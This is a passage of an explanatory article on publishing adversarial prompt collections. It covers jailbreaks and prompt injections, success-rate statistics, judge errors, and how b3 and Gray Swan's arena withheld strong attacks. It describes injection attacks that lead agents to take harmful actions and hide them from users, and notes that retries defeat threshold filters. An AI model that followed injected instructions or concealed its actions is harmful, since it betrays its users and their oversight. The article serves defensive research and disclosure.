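# Filtering, rewording and delaying effective adversarial prompts before publication

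## Adversarial prompt sets and the choice to publish them

An adversarial prompt is text written to make an AI model do something its developer or user does not want. Researchers collect these prompts, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, to measure how often they work and to build better safeguards. Researchers must then decide how much of a collection to publish. Prompts that break safeguards are useful for testing, but people who want to break safeguards can also use them without changes.

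Most adversarial prompts are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to get help that the model would normally refuse. A prompt injection redirects a model from its task, and the user is more often the victim. For example, an attacker emails an instruction to someone whose AI assistant sorts their inbox, and the assistant carries it out as if its owner had typed it. Researchers call an injection indirect when it sits in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In *SoK*, a review of 272 studies, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace injections to models' tendency to carry out instructions from any source, because they lack a mechanism for separating trusted commands from untrusted ones. The difference between jailbreaks and injections also affects who needs to hear about a finding. The company that develops or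 serves a model (the provider) can usually act on a jailbreak itself, whereas an injection may work against many products that other firms have built on the model.

### Where the prompts come from

Some collections of adversarial prompts come from public competitions, in which the organisers put a guarded model online, invite anyone to get past its defences and record every attempt. Players of such a game supplied the prompts for the b3 benchmark, a security test for the models inside AI agents.

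Other researchers gather what people have already posted on forums, in chat groups and on dataset sites. Hong and colleagues merged prompts from 48 existing sources into one file, JailbreakDB, and published it with 445,752 jailbreak entries and 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. Some of the jailbreak entries are plain harmful requests with no trick applied, and the label covers attempts whether or not they succeeded, so the first number is not a count of effective jailbreaks.

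Language models can also write the prompts. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) generated two million candidates and kept the strongest. They first tried 50,000 of them on six small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and gave each prompt one point for every model that produced a harmful answer. They then trained another model on those scores to predict how the remaining prompts would score, so that they did not have to test them all. The top predicted score of six went to 820 prompts, and 6,342 had a predicted score of five. The 820 succeeded in 82% of attempts on GPT-4o and 44% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024 that were not used in the selection. A prompt's success on a model other than the one it was written for is called transfer. Four largely hand-written sets, tested for comparison, succeeded in less than 10% of attempts on each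 of the eight models in the test.

### The success rate of a prompt and of a set

Those percentages are attack success rates, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The term covers both the rate of a single prompt and the rate of a whole set, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a researcher sends each of 100 prompts to a model ten times, for 1,000 attempts. Ninety prompts never work, and the other ten each work nine times out of ten, for 90 successes. The set's rate is 9%, although every prompt in it has a rate of either 0% or 90%. An attacker would want only the ten that work, and if the researcher withholds them, the remaining set has a rate of 0% on that model.

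A prompt's measured success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The original researchers had drawn 392 responses to each harmful request for the higher figure and let the most promising one decide the result, but had drawn only one response for the lower figure. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392. It is therefore hard to sort prompts into safe and unsafe to publish, because a prompt with a 1% success rate looks harmless in a one-try test but is almost certain to work for someone who tries it hundreds of times.

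### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Every success rate depends on a judge, the person or program that reads each response and decides whether the attack achieved its aim. Human judgment is the usual standard, although people sometimes disagree. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three expert annotators agreed 95% of the time. Because human judges are slow and expensive, most researchers use an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with grading instructions. In the same comparison, GPT-4 matched the experts on 88% of cases and several open alternatives matched them on around 80%, while one classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

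Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured judges' precision and recall on 596 outputs that people had labelled. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. A dedicated classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few harmful outputs, but about one in six of its "harmful" verdicts was wrong. Three chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Out of 100 successful jailbreaks, the chat model with the lowest recall would record about six and the one with the highest about 65.

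Automated judges do worst on responses to adversarial prompts. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers in Munich and Montreal had people label outputs that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, then ran four other judges on the same outputs. On average, the four did little better than chance. (The sample excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so this is not their accuracy over a full test run.) The researchers point to several causes. Adversarial prompts can distort a model's output until it no longer resembles the text on which the judge was trained. Models also differ in style, and some subjects are harder to grade than others, such as subtle propaganda compared with explicit violence. Attackers who generate thousands of responses and keep the best one also pick up responses that the judge wrongly flagged as harmful. In one comparison, the method with the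 highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

The share of outputs judged harmful can also depend heavily on which prompt the judge is given with them. Hong and colleagues graded the same saved outputs twice with the same classifier. It marked 3% to 18% of them as harmful when given the original harmful request, and 83% to 94% when given the adversarial prompt instead, depending on which model had helped to write the attack.

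Such errors do not cancel out when researchers compare models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the system scores 0.46. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the system scores 0.60. Anyone comparing the scores would conclude that the first system is safer.

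Both kinds of error matter when deciding what to publish, because a false alarm keeps a harmless prompt out of the public file and a miss lets a working one in. A prompt can also be judged successful without producing real help. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice.

### What a published set is good for, and to whom

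Researchers use published prompt sets to compare models. Hong and colleagues ran 16 jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests and found an average success rate of 4.7% for GPT-5.2 and 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3. But a low success rate does not always mean a model is safe. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% after the attacks had rewritten them, in part because it could no longer interpret the requests.

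Developers also train defences on the prompts. Diao and colleagues paired 2,000 of their prompts with refusals, mixed in 7,000 ordinary instructions and retrained an open-weight model, Llama 3 8B. The attack success rate on their hardest set dropped from 70.37% to 0.37%. It dropped from 44.55% to 19.35% on prompts from a second generator and rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%, on prompts from a third. Training helped most against prompts like those in the training data, so defenders have a reason to want the actual text rather than a description.

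Publishing prompts also lets other researchers check a paper's results. Chouldechova and colleagues could inspect the 160 "harmful" prompts behind a large published evaluation because the original team had released them. Many were innocuous. Of the ten prompts in the political category, complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so the high success rate in that category was weak evidence about safety. Nobody outside that team could have found this if the paper had reported only percentages. The JailbreakBench benchmark publishes successful prompts in full, largely for this reason.

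An attacker can use the same file as easily as a researcher can, and if it lists success rates, it also shows which prompts to try first. The prompts can also transfer to models that the researchers never tested. A provider can patch a model that it serves itself, but nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, cite a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. That figure is for conventional software, where an attacker often has to build a working exploit first, whereas a published prompt only has to be copied.

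Attackers do not automatically gain from such prompts, however. Diao and colleagues fed their hardest prompts into two existing attack generators and tested them on two older open-weight models. By their own figures, the generators did worse with the new prompts than with their usual ones in all four comparisons, although the paper describes the outcome as an improvement.

### Four ways to hold something back, and two reasons

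Researchers who want to publish less than everything have four main measures.

- They can remove the prompts that succeed most often, leaving out everything above a chosen success threshold, as the makers of b3 did.
- They can reword prompts, publishing a paraphrase in place of the original, or redact them, cutting the parts that make them usable.
- They can delay, either under an embargo, during which affected providers know of the finding and the public does not, or through escrow, in which a third party holds the prompts until a set date or condition.
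- They can restrict access, by keeping prompts private, as the industry consortium MLCommons does with part of its safety benchmark, or by gated access, which means giving the file only to people who identify themselves, state a purpose or accept terms.

Lent and colleagues describe limiting what researchers publish as a common way to minimise harm in cybersecurity research, so the idea is older than language models.

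Researchers filter, reword or delay adversarial prompts to prevent misuse and to keep tests valid. Once test prompts are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. A model that has trained on a test will score higher on it than its general safety warrants. The retraining experiment suggests how large this effect can be. After training on prompts that only resembled the hardest set, Llama 3 8B came close to a perfect score on that set, while its results on other attacks changed far less or got slightly worse.

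Preventing misuse and protecting a test often lead to the same decision, and authors do not always state which motive they have, but the two call for different designs. Authors worried about misuse can publish the prompts that fail and should tell the provider about those that work as early as possible. Authors protecting a test have to withhold both, especially from the provider, since it trains the models that will be tested. The reasons for secrecy also end at different times. A jailbreak poses little danger in public once it no longer works on any model in use, but a test prompt is worth hiding for as long as people rely on the score.

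### The checklist behind many release statements

Many papers include a short statement on how the authors limited their release, often because a conference form asked for one. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its completed checklist. One item, "Safeguards", concerns the responsible release of material with a high risk of misuse. In the version that Diao and colleagues filled in, the question covers "data or models", but in the guidelines online in April 2026 it names only models. NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, but acknowledges that good safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to "make a best faith effort". Authors may answer "no" or "n/a", which NeurIPS says is generally not grounds for rejection.

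A "yes" on the form therefore establishes rather little. In their answer, Diao and colleagues wrote that users must agree to a responsible-use policy and that they had filtered out unsafe content, which is odd because the prompts were chosen for their power to elicit unsafe answers. In their ethics statement, they promised the stricter measure of reviewing each application for access. Under a different checklist item, they promised to release the full code and dataset on publication.

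NeurIPS also pushes authors towards openness by expecting every paper to offer some reasonable way of reproducing its results. For its evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers they should be able to access a dataset without a personal request to its authors. It allows gated access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons and through an established, efficient process. But its examples of when to call in an ethics reviewer include a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack proper gating.

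Conferences on language technology use a similar checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which handles their submissions, mentions gated release in it as one possible mitigation. Since 2025, EMNLP, one of these conferences, has published each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix, so readers can at least see the answers. ACL Rolling Review announced this rule in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Before then, the checklists had not changed habits much. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that neither harm minimisation nor disclosure to the affected companies had become common practice.

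## Removing the prompts that succeed most often

The most direct way to limit a release is to test every prompt on some models, remove the prompts that score above a success threshold and publish the rest. Two organisations have documented such releases. Lakera, an AI security company, built the b3 benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and left the strongest attacks out of the public version. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, published 95 of the 8,648 successful attacks from its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Both projects targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as an email account or a web browser.

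### The choices in a threshold rule

To call a prompt strong or weak, researchers have to decide which models to test it on, in what setting and how many times, how to combine the results, and where to set the threshold.

The choice of models matters because a prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones, often because they, like Ministral-8B, could not follow complicated instructions. A researcher who screens prompts on small models to save money may therefore publish some that work on larger ones.

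A prompt can also work reliably on one model and not on a closely related one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers ran 3,212 prompts on twelve models and found that only 151 (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve. A prompt that was reliable on one model was more likely to be reliable on another if both were built from the same base model. Testing four versions of one model is therefore likely to miss more reliable prompts than testing four models from different developers.

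Most products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, before the user's conversation. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used system prompts to give models different personalities and found that their resistance to jailbreaks shifted. A prompt that fails on a model in its default state may therefore work on a product built from the same model.

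The researcher then has to combine each prompt's results across models into one number. The two obvious choices are the mean and the maximum, which can lead to opposite decisions about whether to remove a prompt. The scores in this table are invented, and each is the share of tries in which a prompt works on a model.

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
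| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, a mean rule removes only prompt C. It leaves prompt A in the public file, although anyone who tries A on Model 1 will almost certainly succeed. A maximum rule removes both A and C. A's mean is also lower than B's, so a researcher who withheld the two prompts with the highest means would withhold B and C and publish A. Testing more models makes the problem worse. If A failed on six further models, its mean would drop to 0.10 while its maximum stayed at 0.95.

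The mean is a sensible choice for building a benchmark, because prompts that work on many models are useful for comparing them. The maximum is better for preventing misuse, since an attacker needs a prompt to work only on the model they are attacking. However, using the maximum removes more prompts, and the number removed grows with every model added to the test.

### How much a few tries can tell

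Models do not give the same answer every time, so a measured success rate is an estimate. Suppose a researcher tries each prompt five times on one model and removes any that works three times or more. A prompt with a true rate of 60% ought to go. The chance that it works only twice or less, and so slips through, is

0.4^5 + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4^4 + 10 × 0.6^2 × 0.4^3 ≈ 0.32.

Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 317 would end up in the public file. The next table gives the same calculation for other true rates, and for a test with four times as many tries and the same cutoff.

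| True success rate | Slips through a cut at 3 in 5 | Slips through a cut at 12 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 96% | over 99% |
| 40% | 68% | 94% |
| 60% | 32% | 40% |
| 80% | 6% | 1% |

More tries help to separate prompts well above the cutoff from those well below it, but prompts at the cutoff pass or fail more or less by luck, however many tries they get. A researcher who wants to exclude prompts with a true success rate of 60% therefore has to set the cutoff below 60%. Removing every prompt that works at least eight times in 20 would miss only about 2% of the prompts with a true rate of 60%, but would also remove 58% of those with a true rate of 40%.

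Screening also makes the surviving prompts look weaker than they are. Suppose every prompt in a collection has a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher tries each one five times and removes those that succeed three or more times. About half the prompts will be removed by chance, and the survivors will have an average measured success rate of about 31%, even though their true rate is still 50%. To report how strong the published prompts are, the researcher has to run the survivors again and use only the new results.

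A maximum rule can also remove a weak prompt by chance. A prompt with a true success rate of 30% on each of seven models is well below the cut, yet it has a 71% chance of succeeding in at least three of five attempts on at least one of them. This mistake is tolerable for someone worried about misuse, since it errs towards withholding, but a benchmark builder might mind it more.

### How b3 separates strong attacks from weak ones

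Lakera collected the attacks for b3 through a game, Gandalf Agent Breaker, in which players try to subvert simulated agents. The agents include a travel planner that reads web pages and a shopping assistant with confidential tools. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the game randomly assigned each of 947 players to one of seven models. The game scored every attack from 0 to 100 by how closely the agent's output matched the attacker's aim, and a score above 75 counted as a success. Players submitted 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded.

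The researchers resubmitted all 10,935 attacks to each of the seven models and averaged each attack's scores over models and repetitions. The benchmark has ten agents with three levels of defence each, and they took the seven attacks with the highest averages for each of the 30 combinations. These 210 attacks are about 0.1% of the collection. The researchers keep them out of the public data on ethical grounds and to make it harder for providers to tune their models to the test.

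This rule uses a mean, so it has the weakness that prompt A illustrates. It also ranks the attacks on each agent instead of applying a fixed cutoff, so the eighth-best attack on a poorly defended agent misses the top seven even if it is far stronger than the best attack on a well-defended one. The withheld attacks are a small share of the attacks that worked. If Lakera had published everything except the 210, the public file would have contained 10,725 attacks that had each succeeded at least once.

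The 210 attacks had a mean score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the attacks in the open data. b3 gives partial credit, so these averages are not success rates. When an attacker tries to extract an agent's confidential instructions, for example, the score depends on how much of the text appears in the output in the right order. The test subtracts 0.1 from that share and divides by 0.9, so that chance overlaps score zero. An attack that reveals half of the instructions every time scores 0.44. An attack that reveals all of them in 44% of tries and nothing in the rest would have the same average. A cutoff of 0.75 would let both through, even if the owner of the instructions considered revealing half of them a serious leak.

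The selection picked out attacks that also work on other models. Bazinska and colleagues ran each of the 210 attacks five times at each level of defence on more than 30 models. On average, the seven models from the game were about as vulnerable as the models that no player had targeted. GPT-5, which was not in the game, scored 0.28, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was, scored 0.29. An attacker could therefore expect the withheld attacks to be useful against many models that players had not targeted.

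### The public b3 file and the rankings it gives

Lakera lists the public file, "b3-agent-security-benchmark-weak", with 630 rows. According to Inspect Evals' *b3*, the documentation for the open-source test code, each attack appears three times, once for each level of defence. That makes 210 public attacks, the same number that Lakera withheld. The same listing includes a much larger earlier release, a prompt-injection collection with 279,000 rows.

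Bazinska and colleagues also tested a "low quality" variant of the benchmark to find out whether weaker attacks would change the models' ranking. The variant drops any attack that scored above 0.75 on at least one model, so it would exclude prompts like A, which can work well on one model and still have a low average. The word "weak" in the public file's name would fit this variant, but neither Lakera's listing nor the Inspect Evals page states how Lakera chose the public attacks. Someone who downloads the file therefore cannot assume that no attack in it scored above 0.75 on any model. If Lakera chose the attacks by their average scores, some of them may work very well on one of the seven models.

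Bazinska and colleagues compared model rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. They call the ranking robust to changes in how they selected attacks, and report that attack quality affected it more than anything else they varied in the selection. They show the correlation for the low-quality variant in a chart but don't give the figure in the text. A researcher can probably use weak attacks to tell a well-defended model from a badly defended one, but it would be unwise to trust the order of two models with similar scores.

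### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and its zero-transfer rule

Gray Swan's competition produced a stricter rule. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, excluding exact duplicates, against 13 models over three weeks. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times.

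The researchers assembled a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from these successes, with up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario. They then ran the benchmark on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the competition, to find out which attacks transferred.

An attack's success depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The benchmark has only 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that helped with the analysis, highlights this one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming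 Competition*. Gray Swan had found something similar a year earlier in a larger competition. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest using how well an attack transfers to other models as a rough measure of its strength.

Filtering attacks by the model they were developed on is therefore an easy first step, since any attack that works on the most resistant model is dangerous for nearly all the others. But an attack developed on a weak model may also work on several others, including commercial ones, so someone still has to test it.

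Gray Swan removed the prompts that succeed most often, and published only attacks that had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models, whose providers don't release the parameters. Ninety-five attacks met that condition. They make up 3.5% of the benchmark but at least a quarter of its attacks on Qwen, which number at most nine for each of 41 scenarios, or 369 in total. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the 95 as "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems".

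Only a few organizations get the rest. UK AISI and CAISI get the full competition data, and each partner company gets the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. Everyone else can download the scenarios and judging software, write their own attacks, or ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark.

On that description, a company does not get the attacks that beat its competitors' closed models. This gap matters because the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 were also the most dangerous in the benchmark for every other provider. Apart from Anthropic, only the two government institutes appear to hold them. Sharing them more widely would help other providers train defences, but it would also give competitors the strongest attacks on one company's product.

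### How far zero transfer can be trusted

The researchers ran each attack only once on each model because more runs would have been impractical at this scale. They acknowledge that single runs can be unreliable. When they reran attacks on models where those attacks had already succeeded, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. One failure on a new model is therefore weak evidence that an attack never works there.

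The rerun covered ten closed models, nine from the competition plus Gemini 3 Pro. With one try per model, an attack that has a 10% chance of working on each will fail on all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and so satisfy the zero-transfer rule. An attack that works half the time on one closed model and never on the others has an even chance of passing.

More runs would give a firmer answer. If a prompt fails in all of *n* independent tries on a model, the upper limit on its true success rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 95% after one failed try, 26% after ten, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. To run 95 attacks 299 times on each of ten models, Gray Swan would have needed about 284,000 runs, more than all the attempts in the competition, though it could have reduced that number by dropping an attack at its first success. Fifty-nine runs per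 model would come to about 56,000, which seems affordable for a company that can host such a contest, but would not rule out attacks that work one time in 20.

The definition of success is also a problem. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it. In the competition, only about 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions also met the test for concealment, compared with about 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. If the reruns used the same standard, an attack could have made a closed model take the harmful action without hiding it and still counted as a failure to transfer. This standard suits a study of hidden attacks, but it is too lenient for deciding which prompts to publish, because an email forwarded to a stranger does damage whether or not the user finds out.

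The rule also makes the file much less useful to researchers. By construction, every closed model scored 0% on the 95 attacks, so researchers cannot use the file to tell which of those models is safer. They can still use it to test open-weight models or to check that a copy of the judging software works. Scores can vary much more between models on the public b3 file, where the average is 0.18, but that file is riskier to publish for the same reason.

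### Weak prompts and persistent attackers

A threshold limits how often each prompt works on a single try, but attackers can retry. A prompt with an 18% chance of success on each independent try has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, since 1 − 0.82^10 ≈ 0.86. The table above shows that a filter removing prompts that succeed in at least three of five test tries would let such a prompt through 96% of the time.

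The mean score of 0.18 for the attacks in b3's open data does not show that every attack behaves this way. Ignoring partial credit, an average of 18% could come from a file in which one attack in five works 90% of the time and the others never work. Someone who picked one attack at random from that file and tried it ten times would succeed at least once only about 20% of the time. But an attacker who has the file can try each attack in turn, soon find one that works 90% of the time, and keep using it.

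The risk from a file of prompts grows with its length, even when every prompt in it looks harmless. If 100 prompts each have a 1% chance of success and their results are independent, somebody who tries each one once has a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice the risk grows more slowly, because similar prompts tend to fail together and many prompts fit only one task.

Zou and colleagues measured how the success rate of strong attacks rises with repeated attempts. Participants in their 2025 competition made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and the researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks. With one attempt per task, these attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. The success rate of weak attacks would rise more slowly, but the curve has the same general shape.

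How many tries an attacker gets depends on the kind of attack. Someone with a jailbreak can submit it repeatedly, at least until the provider notices. Someone planting a prompt injection may get only one chance with each victim, but can send the same email to a thousand people. If the injection has an 18% success rate, about 180 of the recipients' agents would follow it.

The right threshold can be calculated from the number of tries. To keep the chance of any success below 10%, the success rate per try has to be below about 1% for ten tries and about 0.1% for 100 tries. Cuts at a score of 0.75, or at three successes in five, are far higher, so they can remove the prompts that work almost immediately but leave many that work eventually.

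People who favour thresholds can reasonably reply that removing the strongest prompts is still worthwhile. Anyone patient enough to try a weak prompt a hundred times could spend that time writing a better one, so publishing the weak prompt gives them little. Publishing a strong prompt gives readers the work of a skilled person. In the Arena, a few participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of those groups came from one person each. Withholding these participants' prompts keeps them from people who lack the skill to write their own.

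These groups also point to a weakness in judging prompts one at a time. The largest contained 63 attacks with only small differences in wording, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a 64th variant happened to fail in testing, a filter that checks each prompt separately would let it through, and a reader could then recover the pattern that all the others share. Researchers can prevent this by removing any prompt whose close variants succeed, whatever its own score. They can automate much of this with existing software that measures how similar two texts are, which Dziemian and colleagues used to find the groups.

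The Arena's attacks are also specific, which is somewhat reassuring. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less about an agent and its tools. They would have to adapt a published attack to their own target, which takes some skill and may stop the attack from working.

### Later models

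Researchers can test prompts only on models that already exist, but the published file stays in circulation for years. This matters less if newer models resist old prompts better, and the findings on that are mixed. *JailMeter* re-tested known jailbreaks and found that they worked less well on newer models, most clearly within a model family. In the Arena reruns, the benchmark attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. However, Bazinska and colleagues found only a slight improvement with release date on b3, and caution that they had few models over a short period. Zou and colleagues also reported limited progress, and their attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

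Even a clear fall in the average success rate would not show that a particular prompt had become less effective. Models with similar training can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so a new version may be safer overall but still fail on a prompt that its predecessor resisted. More capable models are also better at following complicated instructions, including an attacker's. A change of settings can also make a model more vulnerable. The Arena attacks worked on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not.

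The best argument against removing these prompts is that defenders can use them too. A provider can run the whole file on a new model before launch and fix whatever has started to work. That protects users only if the provider does it, and small companies that build products on other firms' models may not. Researchers can also release a withheld prompt later, once it has stopped working, but they cannot recall one that people have already copied. This is a reason to withhold a prompt for now when it is unclear which side of the threshold it falls on.

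### Models that nobody can patch

Surprisingly, under the zero-transfer rule, Gray Swan withheld the attacks that work on models providers can patch, but published attacks that work on Qwen, an open-weight model whose downloaded copies nobody can patch. The rule also doesn't cover other open-weight models, so an attack that works on DeepSeek V3.1 or Kimi K2 as well as on Qwen could still be among the 95.

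Some arguments support this choice. Qwen was the easiest target in the reruns, where 53% of the benchmark attacks succeeded, so anyone who wants to attack it can find a working prompt without Gray Swan's help. Attackers can also download the model and practise for as long as they like with no provider watching for suspicious use, so publishing 95 more attacks gives them little extra help. The attacks may help defenders, since people who build products on open-weight models often have no security team to supply test material.

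These arguments are stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. Someone jailbreaking an open-weight model runs their own copy and can retrain it to stop refusing, so they hardly need the prompt. A prompt injection targets a model that someone else runs, such as the Qwen model behind a company's email assistant. The attacker cannot retrain that copy, so they need a prompt that works on it. The victims are the company's customers, who did not choose the model and probably do not know which one it is. All 95 published attacks are prompt injections.

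The company can still switch to a newer model, screen incoming text for known attacks, or require a person's approval before the agent sends money or data. The published attacks make screening easier if the company knows about them. A researcher who wanted the rule to protect these users could require that a prompt also fail on widely used open-weight models. But attacks that fail on every model would leave very little to study, so the researcher would have to publish attacks that work only on one model that few products still use.

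## Rewording and redacting prompts

A threshold keeps the strongest prompts out of the public file, but those are the prompts other researchers most want to study. Some researchers therefore publish an altered version. They can paraphrase the whole prompt, redact the parts that make it usable, or publish only a description of its type.

### What attackers and researchers lose

Publishing a paraphrase instead of the original prompt denies attackers the exact text and any assurance that their version will work, because the published success rate was measured on the original. Researchers also lose the ability to run the original on a new model and compare the result with earlier ones, though they still get a readable example of the attack.

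The effect of redaction depends on which part the researcher cuts. Many jailbreaks consist of a harmful request and surrounding text that gets the request past the model's safeguards. If the researcher cuts the request, an attacker loses very little because they can insert their own, and other researchers can insert a standard one from a public benchmark. If the researcher cuts the surrounding text, an attacker gets only a plain request that most models refuse, and other researchers learn what the attack was for but not how it worked. Cutting the request still makes sense when the record contains information that is dangerous in itself, such as malicious code in a model's answer.

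If a paper only describes a prompt, attackers have to write it themselves, and so do other researchers. If those researchers get a different result, they cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from their own version of the prompt.

A long description can give away almost as much as the prompt. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read jailbreak papers and turn each attack into working software, which took 28 minutes on average. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code, and the rebuilt versions of these had an average success rate of 86%, compared with 90% in the original papers. The team also rebuilt five other attacks with and without the published code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and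 49 for the most complicated one.

A sentence naming the general type of attack would give the agents far less to work with than a research paper does, though. Many papers print their prompt templates, and the agents copied these word for word. Also, nearly all the target models were versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long replaced.

Shorter descriptions protect better, but other researchers then have to take the results on trust. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 jailbreaks by hand and reported an average success rate of 62% across 25 models. They withheld the text and printed one harmless poem with the same structure. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, Queiroz (2025) objects that this makes the results harder for peers to verify,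 and criticises the study for not separating the features that might explain the prompts' success. Other researchers could attempt that analysis if the text were public.

### Wording and meaning

Some adversarial prompts depend on their exact wording and can fail if a few characters change. Paraphrasing such a prompt makes it safe to publish but useless for testing, since a model that resists the paraphrase may still fail on the original. Other prompts work through their meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves, so the paraphrase may work about as well as the original. The researcher could keep rewording the prompt until it fails, but the result would no longer be a faithful record of the attack.

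Many prompts probably fall somewhere in between. Researchers have to measure how much a prompt depends on its wording, because they can't reliably tell by reading it.

### A before-and-after test

To measure the effect of rewording, a researcher can run the original prompt and the public version on the same models, with the same number of tries, and compare the success rates. Both runs should use the same judge and give it the same statement of the harmful request, since automated judges' verdicts can depend heavily on which prompt they are given.

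Rewording a prompt can look effective when it does nothing if the original gets more tries than the reworded version. If each version has a 20% chance of success per try, the original has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, while the reworded version has a 20% chance of succeeding in a single try.

The researcher also needs to rerun the original prompts. Collections often contain only prompts that succeeded at least once, so their success rate on the attempts that got them included is 100%. If their true rate is 40%, they will succeed about 40% of the time when the researcher reruns them unchanged. Comparing the reworded prompts with the original attempts would therefore wrongly attribute a drop of 60 percentage points to the rewording.

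A large drop in a prompt's success rate is not enough to make it safe to publish, because attackers can retry. The rate after rewording has to fall below the threshold the researcher would apply to an unaltered prompt. Each prompt has to meet that threshold separately, since the average for a file can fall sharply while a few prompts still work as well as before.

The researcher can check whether the reworded file is still useful by testing whether it ranks models in the same order as the original prompts do. A file that no longer works on any model passes the safety test but cannot rank models.

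### Success rates after paraphrase

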